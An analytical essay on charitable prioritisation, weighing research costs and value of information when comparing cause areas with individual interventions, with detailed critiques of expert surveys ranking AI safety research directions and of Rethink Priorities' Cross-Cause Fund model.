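When Open Philanthropy was first exploring causes, it planned about 20 hours for a shallow review and about three months for a deeper one. Suppose reviewing an intervention takes as long as a deep review of a cause, and a researcher costs $150,000 a year. Shallow reviews of five areas would cost about $7,500. Deep reviews of 20 interventions would take one researcher five years and cost $750,000.

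For the donor with $10 million, the deep reviews use up 7.5% of the money, which reduces the gain from 8.2 to 7.6 times. A donor with $1 million would have only a quarter left to give. With good estimates, she would still achieve twice as much as by funding the median intervention. With poor estimates, she would achieve only 0.6 times as much, so skipping the research would be better.

The smaller donor would do better to study fewer interventions. Deep reviews of five would cost $187,500. With good estimates, the gain would be 3.7 times, or 3 times after subtracting the cost of the reviews. The first few reviews add the most, because each additional one raises the expected value of the best intervention by less. If several donors share the results, more reviews become worthwhile.

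### When more detail would change nothing

The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if you learn more before making it. Suppose a donor with $10 million can fund either an interpretability grant that would do 10 units of good or a campaign for a bill that would do either 2 or 14, with equal probability. The campaign averages 8, so she would fund the grant. If a study could reveal the campaign's true value, half the time she would switch and get 14, and otherwise she would stay with the grant and get 10. That averages 12, so the study is worth 2 units. If the good done is proportional to the money left, it would be worth spending up to a sixth of her money on the study.

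A study that gives the right answer only three times in four is worth 0.5 units, or at most about $480,000. If the campaign could produce no more than 9 units, even a perfect study would be worth nothing. The donor would fund the grant whatever the result, so she would have no reason to study the campaign even if she were very unsure about it.

For the same reason, a coarse comparison is enough when the gap between two areas is much larger than the uncertainty about it. Suppose that, after correcting for regression to the mean, one area seems 100 times as good as another, and the estimate for each area could easily be off by a factor of three (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale). The chance that the ranking is wrong is then about 0.2%. If one area seems only 10 times as good and each estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten, the chance is 24%, and further research could well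 change the decision.

Detail is also useless when every plausible finding leads to the same action. A donor who plans to fund both teams building monitors for hidden goals doesn't need to know which team is better, unless the answer would change how much each gets.

Some choices are between whole areas. A student picks a field for a PhD years before she knows which projects will be open to her. Large funders face a similar choice, as *Strategic Cause Selection* describes. Coefficient Giving first investigates whether an area has enough opportunities above its cost-effectiveness bar. If so, it launches a fund and hires a leader, who then looks for the best grants. The first stage requires some knowledge of specific grants, because the organisation has to estimate how many clear the bar, but it can leave a full ranking to the new leader.

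Finally, useful detail may be impossible to get. If estimates of interventions correlate with the truth at only 0.1, choosing the highest-rated of 20 does about 1.35 times as much good as choosing at random, and paying for the reviews would cost a donor with $1 million far more than she gained. This favours comparing areas only if she can judge areas better than interventions, and she may not be able to.

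Value of information also shows which inputs deserve more research. Critics told GiveWell that because it doesn't state how uncertain its key inputs are, it may miss chances to study the ones that affect its results most. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell responds to a related criticism, that it is exposed to the optimizer's curse. It says it mostly guards against the curse by adjusting key inputs sceptically. For deworming, it multiplied the measured effect on income by 0.13. This adjustment corrects the estimate but doesn't show whether another deworming study would change where the money goes.

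### Rethink Priorities' eight conditions

*Doing Prioritization Better* lists eight conditions that should lead people to favour one type of prioritisation over another. The selection rule and the value of information support most of them, with qualifications.

| Condition | What the team recommends comparing | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The best interventions are scattered across causes | Interventions across causes | Holds if estimates are good enough to find them |
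| People are confident about their values and about which cause is best | Interventions within that cause | Holds, because more research on causes would change nothing |
| Causes differ a lot and the interventions within them differ little | Causes | Holds if the estimates of causes are reliable |
| Individual interventions differ enormously | Interventions across causes | Fails if the estimates are poor |
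| Detailed information is unobtainable | Causes | Holds if causes are easier to judge |
| People strongly want to avoid achieving nothing | Causes, and interventions across causes | Depends on attitudes to risk, which the rule leaves out |
| The world is changing rapidly | Causes, in brief investigations | Holds in part |
| One cause is decisively more cost-effective in practice | Interventions within that cause | Holds, because the choice of cause is settled |

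A coarse comparison can be enough mainly when estimates for specific interventions are unreliable. If interventions had a log spread of 1.0 but their estimates had only a 0.2 correlation with the truth, choosing the best of 20 would give a 2.4-fold gain, slightly less than the coarse choice among five areas with half the spread. The team treats the size of the differences and the difficulty of getting information as separate conditions, but the gain depends on the size of the differences multiplied by the reliability of the estimates.

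People who are confident that AI safety is the best cause should still be careful about comparing only interventions within it. They have usually reached that view by comparing noisy estimates, and the cause that comes out on top in such a comparison is the one most likely to be overrated.

People who hate the thought of achieving nothing have a reason to spread their money across projects. If two independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. But a donor can split her money between two good projects without knowing which is better, so she needs less precision than the team's recommendation suggests. The team also proposes estimating the value of information for each type of prioritisation, either in advance or by looking back at recent research. This would directly test its view that the movement does too little research across causes.

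### Accepting rough estimates only by a wide margin

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) starts with a week of desk research on each cause. If the cause looks at least ten times as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity, CEARCH spends two more weeks on it, which includes interviewing experts. If the cause still meets that threshold, CEARCH spends another four weeks on it and may commission surveys and quantitative models. The threshold is high because shallow research tends to overestimate cost-effectiveness.

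Screening causes in stages saves a lot of work. If four of 20 causes pass the first stage and one passes the second, the research takes 32 weeks. Studying all 20 through every stage would take 140 weeks.

Whether tenfold is the right margin depends on how reliable the early estimates are. Suppose a typical cause does a tenth as much good as a top charity, and a week of research finds a cause that looks ten times as good as the charity, and therefore 100 times as good as the typical cause. If early estimates correlate with the truth at 0.7, about half of that lead on the log scale is real (0.7² = 0.49), which makes the cause roughly as good as the charity. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about four times as good, and with 0.5, only a third as good.

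A donor in AI safety could use the same approach. She might choose a project she already trusts as a fallback, and replace it based on a rough estimate only if the new project looks ten times better. She would reject some good projects because she underestimated them, but she would still have the fallback. For speculative research, where a correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic, even a threshold of ten times could be too low.

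### Where a coarse comparison misleads

An area's average can hide harmful projects. About a fifth of the US social programmes in Todd's data did harm. Suppose 80% of the projects in one area do 10 units of good per $1 million and the other 20% do 30 units of harm. The average is 2 units, so the area ranks below one where every project does 4. But a donor who can recognise and avoid the harmful projects would get 10 units in the first area. She can do this without a precise model if she can answer a narrower question, such as whether a safety technique would mainly help companies release powerful systems sooner.

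A ranking of areas can also mislead when the best project in a weaker area beats a typical project in a stronger one. Suppose the stronger area's median project is five times as good as the weaker area's, and each area has 20 projects with a log spread of 0.7. With good estimates, the donor's pick from the weaker area would be 8.2 times as good as that area's median project, and so 1.6 times as good as the stronger area's median project. With poor estimates, the pick would be only half as good as the stronger area's median project.

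If a donor can choose equally well in both areas, her pick from the stronger area will usually be about five times as good. The best of the 40 projects is in the weaker area slightly less than 10% of the time. The ranking of areas is therefore most likely to mislead a donor who can judge projects much better in one area than in the other, or who chooses the stronger area and then funds whatever she finds there.

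Comparing whole cause areas is enough when the gap between them is as large as the one between health in poor countries and health in the UK. Someone who chose UK health could not have made up the difference by choosing well among UK interventions.

### Whether short AI timelines make other causes useless

Some people now argue that AI will change the world so soon, and so completely, that work on other causes is nearly useless. This is a cause-level argument, since anyone who accepts it can rule out thousands of projects without looking at any of them. Rethink Priorities examined three versions of the argument and found all of them too strong.

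In the optimistic version, AI that shares our goals will solve the other problems. Rethink Priorities replied that a lack of intelligence is not the only obstacle to solving them. AI might invent cheap cultured meat, for example, but companies would still have to build the factories, governments would have to allow its sale, and people would have to be willing to eat it. Meat companies would have AI too, and could use it to make factory farming more profitable. The argument would also count against working on AI safety, because an AI that solves every other problem might solve that one as well.

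Even if AI will probably kill everyone, other work can still matter, contrary to the pessimistic version of the argument. A 10% chance of extinction removes only about 10% of the value of a project whose benefits come later, and the chance would have to be 90% to cut that value tenfold. Benefits that arrive before extinction aren't lost in either case. A bednet lasts about three years, so a donor would have to expect extinction very soon for it to affect her decision to buy nets.

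In the third version, donors should save their money until they can see what the world needs, because AI will change everything unpredictably. Rethink Priorities answered that organisations lose their expertise while they wait, and that some knowledge, such as what makes chickens suffer, will probably stay useful. Unpredictable change is also a problem for present work on AI.

Commenters objected that few people need a claim this extreme. One said the main reason to prioritise AI is that it matters more, even if it doesn't change the value of other work. Another suggested that AI might reduce the value of other causes by 50–90%. The researchers replied that a single discount for all causes would be another crude rule, because AI makes some projects more valuable. For instance, if AI systems can tell people how to build biological weapons, it becomes more important to make the ingredients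 harder to buy.

A coarse comparison between areas can settle whether AI matters more if the gap is large enough. Whether AI makes other work pointless depends on each project's timing and the obstacles it faces. A discount of 50–90% divides a project's value by 2 to 10. If AI safety is 100 times as good as the alternative, nobody needs to calculate the discount. If it is only five times as good, a project in the other area is still a serious competitor if it keeps its full value, but not if it loses 90%. A donor who has already chosen animal welfare should still check each project's exposure to AI, because two projects in that area could differ tenfold for this reason alone.

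### How long an estimate stays useful

Estimates also go out of date sooner when conditions change rapidly. *Doing Prioritization Better* recommends brief, cause-level investigations at such times, so that people can adjust quickly. It adds that organisations with deep expertise in one area find it harder to switch to another when the evidence changes.

In AI safety, several inputs can change within a year or two. At the growth rate Hazem cites, the number of researchers doubles about every three years, and under logarithmic returns each doubling halves the value of one more researcher. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive can change even faster. If it arrives a year sooner than expected, Hazem's student from the class of 2029 loses more than a quarter of her 3.6 working years, while a grant that produces results this year loses almost nothing. A small change in the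 forecast could therefore reverse the ranking of a training programme and a research project.

AI systems that do alignment research would change the tractability of different projects by different amounts. Suppose a campaign for a bill looks twice as good as a grant to an interpretability team that is building a monitor. If AI tools triple what the team can do with the money, while the campaign still has to wait for the legislature, the grant becomes 1.5 times as good as the campaign. But the same tools would help other teams, and if one of them would then probably build the monitor anyway, the share of the benefit due to the donor's money might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Together, the two changes leave the grant with 60% of its original value, and the campaign is again well ahead.

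Under the selection rule, a detailed ranking loses more value than a coarse one as its estimates age. Suppose two years of change halve the correlation between old estimates and the truth, from 0.7 to 0.35. The gain from choosing among 20 interventions falls from 8.2 to 2.9 times, and the gain from choosing among five areas falls from 2.6 to 1.6 times. The detailed ranking is still more useful, but it has lost about two-thirds of its value and takes 100 times as much work to redo. One researcher would need five years for the 20 deep reviews, so the ranking may be out of date before it is finished.

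However, a donor rarely has to redo everything. If her model has a separate input for when dangerous systems arrive, she can change that number and recalculate every project in minutes. If she had used a single tractability score instead, she would have to remember what timing she had assumed when she chose the score. Some changes, such as a new estimate of the probability of catastrophe, don't affect the ranking of two monitor projects.

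A precise estimate of something that is about to change is the detail most likely to be wasted. One example is an estimate of how many months a team needs for work that AI systems may soon speed up. A donor who expects rapid change could study five projects instead of 20, record the date and source of each input, and make the grants soon after the reviews.

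## How experts have ranked AI safety research directions

A donor who has chosen AI safety but lacks the resources to model twenty projects could ask researchers what they would fund. Expert scoring falls between comparing cause areas and modelling single projects. Experts rate many research directions on a few questions, and an analyst combines the ratings into a ranking. The directions are much narrower than "AI safety" or even "interpretability", and each takes about two minutes to rate.

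Most overviews of the field don't rank research directions. For example, the 2025 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities describes directions without ordering them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) labels open questions by type of problem and by who should work on them. Those labels help a donor find the right people, but they don't show which question is most worth funding.

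### The 2025 survey of technical research

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked AI safety research directions in *Expert Survey*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 20 categories and 105 sub-areas. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written notable papers in each sub-area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the sub-areas within them, which produced 546 assessments, about five per sub-area.

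Respondents were told to expect to spend about ten minutes on each category. At that rate, all the assessments together would have taken roughly 17 hours of expert time, less than the 20 hours Open Philanthropy once planned for a shallow review of one cause.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Importance: "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area and implementing the resulting solutions" would, in the survey's words, "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
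- Tractability: "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the sub-area's underlying challenges.

A direction's "promise" score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, with a maximum of 25. These are the top ten, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| | Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
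|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow (scaling patterns) | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
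| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how groups of AI agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from more capable models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

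O'Brien and colleagues classify six of these ten as work on evaluating dangerous capabilities. The mathematical theory of deep learning ranked last, and one sub-area scored only 4.67.

Their summary also lists eight sub-areas that respondents considered important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, though the matching table has nine. Most involve security engineering. Access control, for example, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. One of the nine, understanding how language models reason, is also 12th on the list of most promising sub-areas. O'Brien and colleagues say they limited that list to sub-areas averaging at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but this one averaged 3.5 for tractability.

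They find it encouraging that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one sub-area 4 or higher on both questions. I don't think this is strong evidence, because the average respondent rated about ten sub-areas in fields of their own choosing and had to rate only one of them highly to be counted.

The published ranking covers 76 sub-areas, because the other 29 received fewer than three ratings on at least one question. It omits five whole categories, including fairness, privacy and accountability. It also omits tests of whether AI can automate AI research.

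### What the two questions leave out

The survey uses two ratings in place of the six inputs in the precise model of the donor's monitor. Respondents rate importance on the assumption that people implement the solutions, which sets the chance of adoption to 1. A monitor that every company would install could therefore score the same as one that nobody would pay for.

The score also can't show that research is harmful, because promise is never lower than 1. One respondent worried that research on scaling patterns, the top-ranked sub-area, could also advance dangerous capabilities enough to offset its safety benefits. The threshold for severe harm also doesn't distinguish between harms of different scales. Safeguards against accidents that kill 200 people and safeguards against extinction could both get a 5 for importance.

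The survey left out neglectedness, though answers to its tractability question could in principle reflect it. That question was about what an additional $10 million would achieve, so a respondent who knew that a field was crowded could give it a lower rating. But the survey didn't include how much funding each field already received. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy had already given $25 million for benchmarks of AI agents, and a respondent unaware of this might overestimate what another $10 million would achieve.

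They nevertheless conclude that dangerous-capability evaluations are underfunded. Their evidence is thin, since only five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle.

The ratings are also ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distance between steps. "Strongly agree" might stand for twice as much risk reduction as "agree", or ten times as much. The highest promise score is 4.6 times the lowest, but this doesn't imply that a dollar spent on the top-rated direction does 4.6 times as much good as one spent on the lowest-rated.

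### Whether first place differs from tenth

Scaling patterns ranked first based on three importance ratings and four tractability ratings. The importance ratings averaged 5, so all three must have been 5. If one had been 4, scaling patterns would have scored 19.83 and come third.

O'Brien and colleagues published variances for only 15 sub-areas, which don't include those ranked first and tenth. For these two, we can use the variances of sub-areas where respondents agreed closely, which were roughly 0.5 or less. If every rating had a variance of 0.5, the gap between first and tenth place would have a standard error of about 3.3, which is the typical size of the error from having so few raters.

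The actual gap is 3.25. If the two sub-areas were equally promising, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. With a variance of 2, which is typical of the sub-areas where respondents disagreed most, the standard error would be 6.5. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether the first-ranked sub-area is more promising than the tenth.

Small samples also push sub-areas towards both ends of the ranking. The top three and the bottom three all had three or four ratings per question, while the five sub-areas with at least 14 ratings ranked between 6th and 25th. Because of the regression to the mean described earlier, a repeat of the survey would probably put different sub-areas at the top.

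Larger gaps are more informative. Checking whether interpretability methods are reliable scored 17.5, while feature and circuit analysis, which traces a model's behaviour to its internal parts, scored 10.86. That gap is about twice its standard error. The result is surprising because researchers interviewed for *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* had named mechanistic interpretability, which includes circuit analysis, among the directions that most excited them. But the interviews were not a systematic survey, and respondents in 2025 disagreed more about feature and circuit analysis than about almost anything else.

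The standard errors don't account for a bias that more responses would not fix. People rated the fields they worked in, so differences between categories could reflect which group was more enthusiastic about its own work. Self-promotion can't explain every rating, since respondents who chose deep-learning theory gave its sub-areas average importance ratings of only 2 to 2.67. Still, nobody had to compare deep-learning theory with tests for biological dangers. If every respondent rated the same five sub-areas, an analyst could see which groups score more generously and adjust for it.

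### How much the category tells a donor

Within AI safety, the survey's average scores for promise vary more between categories than within them, with about 63% of the variance between the 15 categories with data and 37% within them. O'Brien and colleagues don't report this split, so we calculated it from their published averages.

| Category | Average promise | Lowest to highest | Sub-areas |
|---|---|---|---|
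| Evaluations for specific dangers | 19.8 | 19.1–20.2 | 3 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 17.5 | 16.6–18.4 | 6 |
| Science of evaluation | 16.5 | 15.5–18.6 | 5 |
| Learning, reasoning and scaling | 15.8 | 8.6–21.3 | 3 |
| Interpretability and transparency | 13.5 | 10.9–17.5 | 7 |
| Hardware and infrastructure security | 13.4 | 10.7–15.7 | 7 |
| Cybersecurity for AI models | 12.8 | 8.0–18.1 | 6 |
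| Theoretical foundations and provable safety | 10.7 | 8.0–13.1 | 6 |
| Deep-learning theory | 6.6 | 4.7–8.9 | 4 |

Random groups of the same sizes would put only about 19% of the variance between groups, so sorting sub-areas into groups does not by itself explain the 63%. Without the four sub-areas in deep-learning theory, the share falls to about 54%.

As in the health data, errors in single scores inflate the variance within categories. Here they also inflate the variance between categories, because largely the same few people rated every sub-area in a category, so a generous group raises all of that category's scores. We can't tell which effect is larger. I conclude only that the category matters and that a lot still depends on the sub-area. A donor interested in interactions between AI agents loses little by ignoring the sub-areas, but the choice matters more in cybersecurity, where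 the highest score is more than twice the lowest.

Even a sub-area is broader than a single project, and it may be unclear which sub-area a project belongs to. The monitor for hidden goals could fit three, each in a different category: finding hidden abilities (ranked 6th), controlling untrusted models (15th), or eliciting what a model knows but does not reveal (39th). The donor could choose whichever label made her project look best, so she should read the descriptions and ask people in all three fields about the project itself.

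### Adding effort and neglectedness

A ranking published in July 2026 includes some of what the earlier survey left out. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, compared 68 projects for securing AI systems, including policy work. The team came mainly from the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND. Fourteen experts took part in a workshop to rate importance, seven others rated the effort required, and researchers counted existing efforts on each project. The formula was:

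cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

If two groups are already working on a project, a third group gets credit for one third of the project's value. This roughly accounts for neglectedness, but it treats a small research team and a large government programme as equal, and it misses confidential work inside companies.

The projects ranked very differently on importance and cost-effectiveness. The project rated most important, a national strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, scored 46.9 for importance but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. The project rated most cost-effective, an online hub of security guidance, scored 8.75 for importance and 2.29 for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues say that two projects were in both top tens, but by their own scores only methods for auditing the security of AI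 companies were in both.

They also tried to fix the problem of ordinal ratings by converting the five importance ratings into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. The new scale allows for harm and for very large differences in value, but it gives a single top rating as much weight as ten ratings of 4. For example, if three experts rate one project 5, 5 and 2, and another 4, 4 and 4, both projects average 4 on the original scale, but the first averages 67 and the second 10 after conversion.

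The published average implies that nine people rated the deterrence strategy and that four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, the strategy would have dropped from first place to seventh. The top of this ranking is therefore about as fragile as the top of the 2025 survey's ranking.

Some of the authors also had a financial interest in the results. Irregular sells security audits and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Auditing and red-teaming specifications ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness in the published scores. Irregular's researchers helped design the method, but outside experts rated importance. The authors disclosed the conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

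In both rankings, confidential computing, which protects a model's weights and data while the model is running, did better on importance than on practicality. Respondents in 2025 gave it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. In the 2026 ranking, it came fourth for importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly says that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. The agreement between the rankings is better evidence than a project's exact place on either list, because the two panels answered different questions. A donor with $10 million should probably leave confidential computing to larger funders, unless she finds a project that removes one specific obstacle.

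### Technical research against governance

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance, so their ranking can't help a donor choose between interpretability and a campaign for a bill. Earlier surveys had covered governance. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts about safety and governance practices, and Rethink Priorities surveyed people in the field about intermediate goals in AI governance. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the experts in the Schuett survey also rated dangerous-capability evaluations among the most promising directions. This makes the high scores for evaluations in 2025 somewhat more credible.

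A more recent survey put both kinds of work on one list. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of a small 2026 conference on existential risk. Respondents were given 14 sub-fields and could choose up to three that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents.

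The respondents were asked where to add resources, so their answers don't show that they thought technical research was less valuable. Someone who thinks technical research is essential may also think it already gets enough resources.

Respondents also rated whether dangers should receive less or more attention, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The danger of people using AI to seize power averaged +0.78, while the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves averaged −0.14. The negative figure came almost entirely from respondents who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more resources. Two donors who would judge every project in the same way could therefore still disagree about priorities because they expect artificial general intelligence at different times.

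A much larger group of 272 experts also expressed concern about concentrated power in a study described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026). They rated 24 risks over three rounds and placed the centralisation of power among the five sources of the most severe harm over the next five years. This supports the importance of the problem, but the study ranked risks, not ways to reduce them. The 2025 survey included technical methods for preventing the concentration of power, but this was one of the 29 sub-areas that received too few ratings to rank.

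Commenters on the leaders' survey objected to how the organisers chose the participants. One estimated that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and added that the reading list had included prominent essays urging more work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter thought the conference was too large for everyone there to count as a leader, and that the averages therefore mixed the views of leading thinkers with those of many others.

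The question about dangers was also ambiguous. According to the first commenter, some people may have wanted more resources for everything, while others may have assumed a fixed total and given negative scores to whatever they would cut. The −0.14 for AI takeover could therefore reflect how people read the question as much as what they would fund. Asking each respondent to divide a fixed $100 million among the options would remove this ambiguity.

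## How funders and researchers combine the two levels

Expert scoring is one way to avoid modelling every project, and searching in stages is another. The donor first compares areas with little effort, studies projects only in the areas that look promising, then uses what she learns about the projects to correct her ranking of areas. Even Davis, who criticises cause-level scores, calls size, tractability and neglectedness reasonable starting points, though he complains that people often stop there.

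### Why areas usually come first

In *Factoring cost-effectiveness*, Cotton-Barratt gives the main argument for choosing areas before projects. Settling on a few areas first removes most of the work of evaluating projects, while finding the best projects first removes much less of the work of evaluating areas.

Suppose a donor faces ten areas with 20 projects each. If she assesses the areas first and keeps only two, she has 40 projects to review. If she starts with the projects, she has to review all 200, and the ten with the highest leverage ratios will typically come from six or seven areas. Starting with the projects would therefore save her only three or four area assessments and add 160 project reviews.

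He adds that an area can be worth identifying even if it has no good projects yet, because funders can advertise the gap and hope someone fills it. He would also use different methods to judge areas and projects. Most people have poor intuitions about whole areas because they rarely find out how much good the work did, so explicit models are unusually helpful there. A project's advantage over its area depends mainly on the plan, the team and the organisation. People have more experience judging those, and funders could borrow methods from investors who value companies.

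With this order, a donor who rejects an area never sees an outstanding project there and has little reason to look again, which is the weakness that worried Plant.

Reviewing two projects from each of the eight rejected areas would guard against this. It would add 16 reviews, for a total of 56 instead of 200. If four of the 20 projects in a rejected area are good enough to fund, two random picks have a 37% chance of including at least one of them. If the area has a single outstanding project, the chance of finding it is only 10%. She could therefore pick one project at random, to check her view of the area as a whole, and ask people who work there to nominate the other, to look for an outstanding project.

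One good result shouldn't reverse the ranking, because the best of 16 noisy estimates is probably too high. But it would justify reviewing several more projects in that area.

### Dickens's review of AI safety

In 2025 Rethink Priorities commissioned Dickens to review the whole field of AI safety and governance for neglected interventions. He had three months, so he narrowed the review to advocacy about the existential risk from AI and to making transformative AI (AI that radically changes society) go well for animals. He acknowledged that he had no background in policy and had spent an hour on some topics that could fill a PhD dissertation.

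He excluded three large groups of work.

- **Technical safety research.** He believed it received much more money than policy work, though he had not seriously tried to estimate the amounts. Several grantmakers were already looking for neglected technical ideas, and he thought he was badly placed to find more.
- **Policy research.** He cited an estimate from LinkedIn data that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates by three to one. Research also takes time to pay off, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25–75%.
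- **Other risks from advanced AI**, such as the mistreatment of digital minds, misuse of AI and the gradual disempowerment of humanity. If transformative AI can help solve these problems, he saw little benefit in working on them now. If it can't, he saw little hope of solving them in time. He was quite uncertain about this exclusion and said the decision deserved much more attention than he gave it.

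Animal welfare could have fallen into the third group, but Dickens kept it because he already knew of projects there that might work. His knowledge of specific projects therefore changed his choice of area.

He also made a rough numerical case for it. Even if an AI aligned with human values has an 80% chance of being good for animals, a 20% chance of a bad outcome remains, and work on AI and animals receives much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. If it receives 5% as much, the problem is a fifth as large, and the two problems are equally tractable, each extra dollar does four times as much good. But if the animal problem is more than four times harder to make progress on, an extra dollar does more good in AI safety, and Kwa considers differences of that size well within the normal range.

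Dickens then listed projects in his two areas. For most of them, he noted how they would help, who was already working on them, and the arguments for and against. He chose four and deliberately did not rank them.

| Project | Main reason for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to policymakers about existential risk | They have more influence over policy than the public does | Most factors don't predict whether lobbying succeeds |
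| Draft AI legislation | Many politicians would sponsor a bill but not write one | Few people do this work, and the best content depends on one's views about AI risk |
| Persuade AI companies to train models to consider animals | One leading company already uses an animal welfare benchmark | Today's training methods may fail on far more capable systems |
| Look for ways to help animals that work on short timelines | Three to six months of research could produce useful results | Earlier research found few such ideas |

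The reasoning behind the four projects varies in depth. Dickens's calculation favoured talking to policymakers over public protests, but he joked that he had done it on "the back of a very small envelope". He arrived at the training project after about a week of research, mostly spent talking to people who knew more. He liked the idea of pushing directly for an international treaty but left it out because he didn't know how anyone would do it well.

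He took the possibility of harm seriously. He believes that warnings about AI have often backfired by convincing people that AI is important and that they should build it first. His research found that peaceful protests increased public support, and he infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, though he admits he has no direct evidence for that inference.

Narrowing early let Dickens examine particular projects in two areas in three months. But the review doesn't show whether drafting bills is better than the best unfunded interpretability project, because he never looked at one. Other grantmakers search for technical projects, which is a good reason for him not to repeat their search but a weaker reason for a donor not to fund what they find. He could have asked three of those grantmakers for the best proposal they couldn't fund, and compared those three with his four.

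In 2016, he judged a fundraising organisation partly by the money it had already moved. An undrafted bill has no comparable record, so in 2025 he relied much more on the features of whole areas.

### Comparing funds instead

The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026, works at a level between areas and projects. It pools donations and divides them among eight giving funds: two for global health, three for animal welfare, and one each for nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI safety. Rethink Priorities would prefer to compare specific interventions but lacks the staff to assess a wide range of them. Each fund's managers already vet projects, and researchers can estimate how much good a fund does and how quickly its returns fall as it grows.

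The model first estimates each fund's results in units that suit its work, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering averted. It then scores the funds under 14 worldviews, which are combinations of moral and factual beliefs. At launch, each worldview specified:

- moral weights, for comparing outcomes such as a year of human life and a year of suffering for a shrimp
- how much to count effects in each of six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years from now
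- an attitude to risk, such as maximising expected value or giving extra weight to avoiding harm
- a discount on work outside AI safety, in case an AI catastrophe cuts its benefits short

Rethink Priorities assigns each worldview a credence, or probability. Several aggregation methods then turn the scores into a budget. Some of these methods model the worldviews as delegates in a parliament, bargaining over the money. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, there are now six methods, down from nine at launch, and the final split is a weighted average of their results. The model allocates the money $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score after each instalment.

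Commenters on the launch post cited a split that gave 46% to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than a reduction in catastrophic risk.

### How far the result moves

In the worked examples in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, the answer depends strongly on the inputs. The examples use simplified worldviews, so none shows the fund's actual split.

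| Worldview | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values only humans, counts the far future, neutral about risk | $10 million | Biosecurity 100% |
| The same | $100 million | Biosecurity 60%, nuclear 40% |
| The same, but sceptical of the best outcomes | $10 million | GiveWell 100% |
| 80% sceptical and 20% neutral, each spending its own share | $10 million | GiveWell 80%, biosecurity 20% |
| The same mixture, with the scores averaged | $10 million | Biosecurity 100% |
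| 45% neutral, 40% sceptical and focused on animals, 15% sceptical and focused on people alive now | $100 million | Animals 40%, biosecurity 27%, nuclear 18%, GiveWell 15% |

Averaging the scores favours whichever worldview has the biggest numbers. Under the neutral worldview, biosecurity scores about 10<sup>31</sup>, because the score includes all the future generations that extinction would prevent, while GiveWell scores about 20,000. The entire $10 million would still go to biosecurity with a credence of only 5% in the neutral worldview, based on the published scores.

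The AI safety fund receives nothing in any of these examples. Its score is a tenth of biosecurity's under the neutral worldview and negative under the sceptical one. Rethink Priorities explains that the sceptical view treats the most likely outcome of work on catastrophic risks as slightly harmful. The score is probably also negative because this view heavily discounts the best 2.5% of outcomes but counts the worst ones in full.

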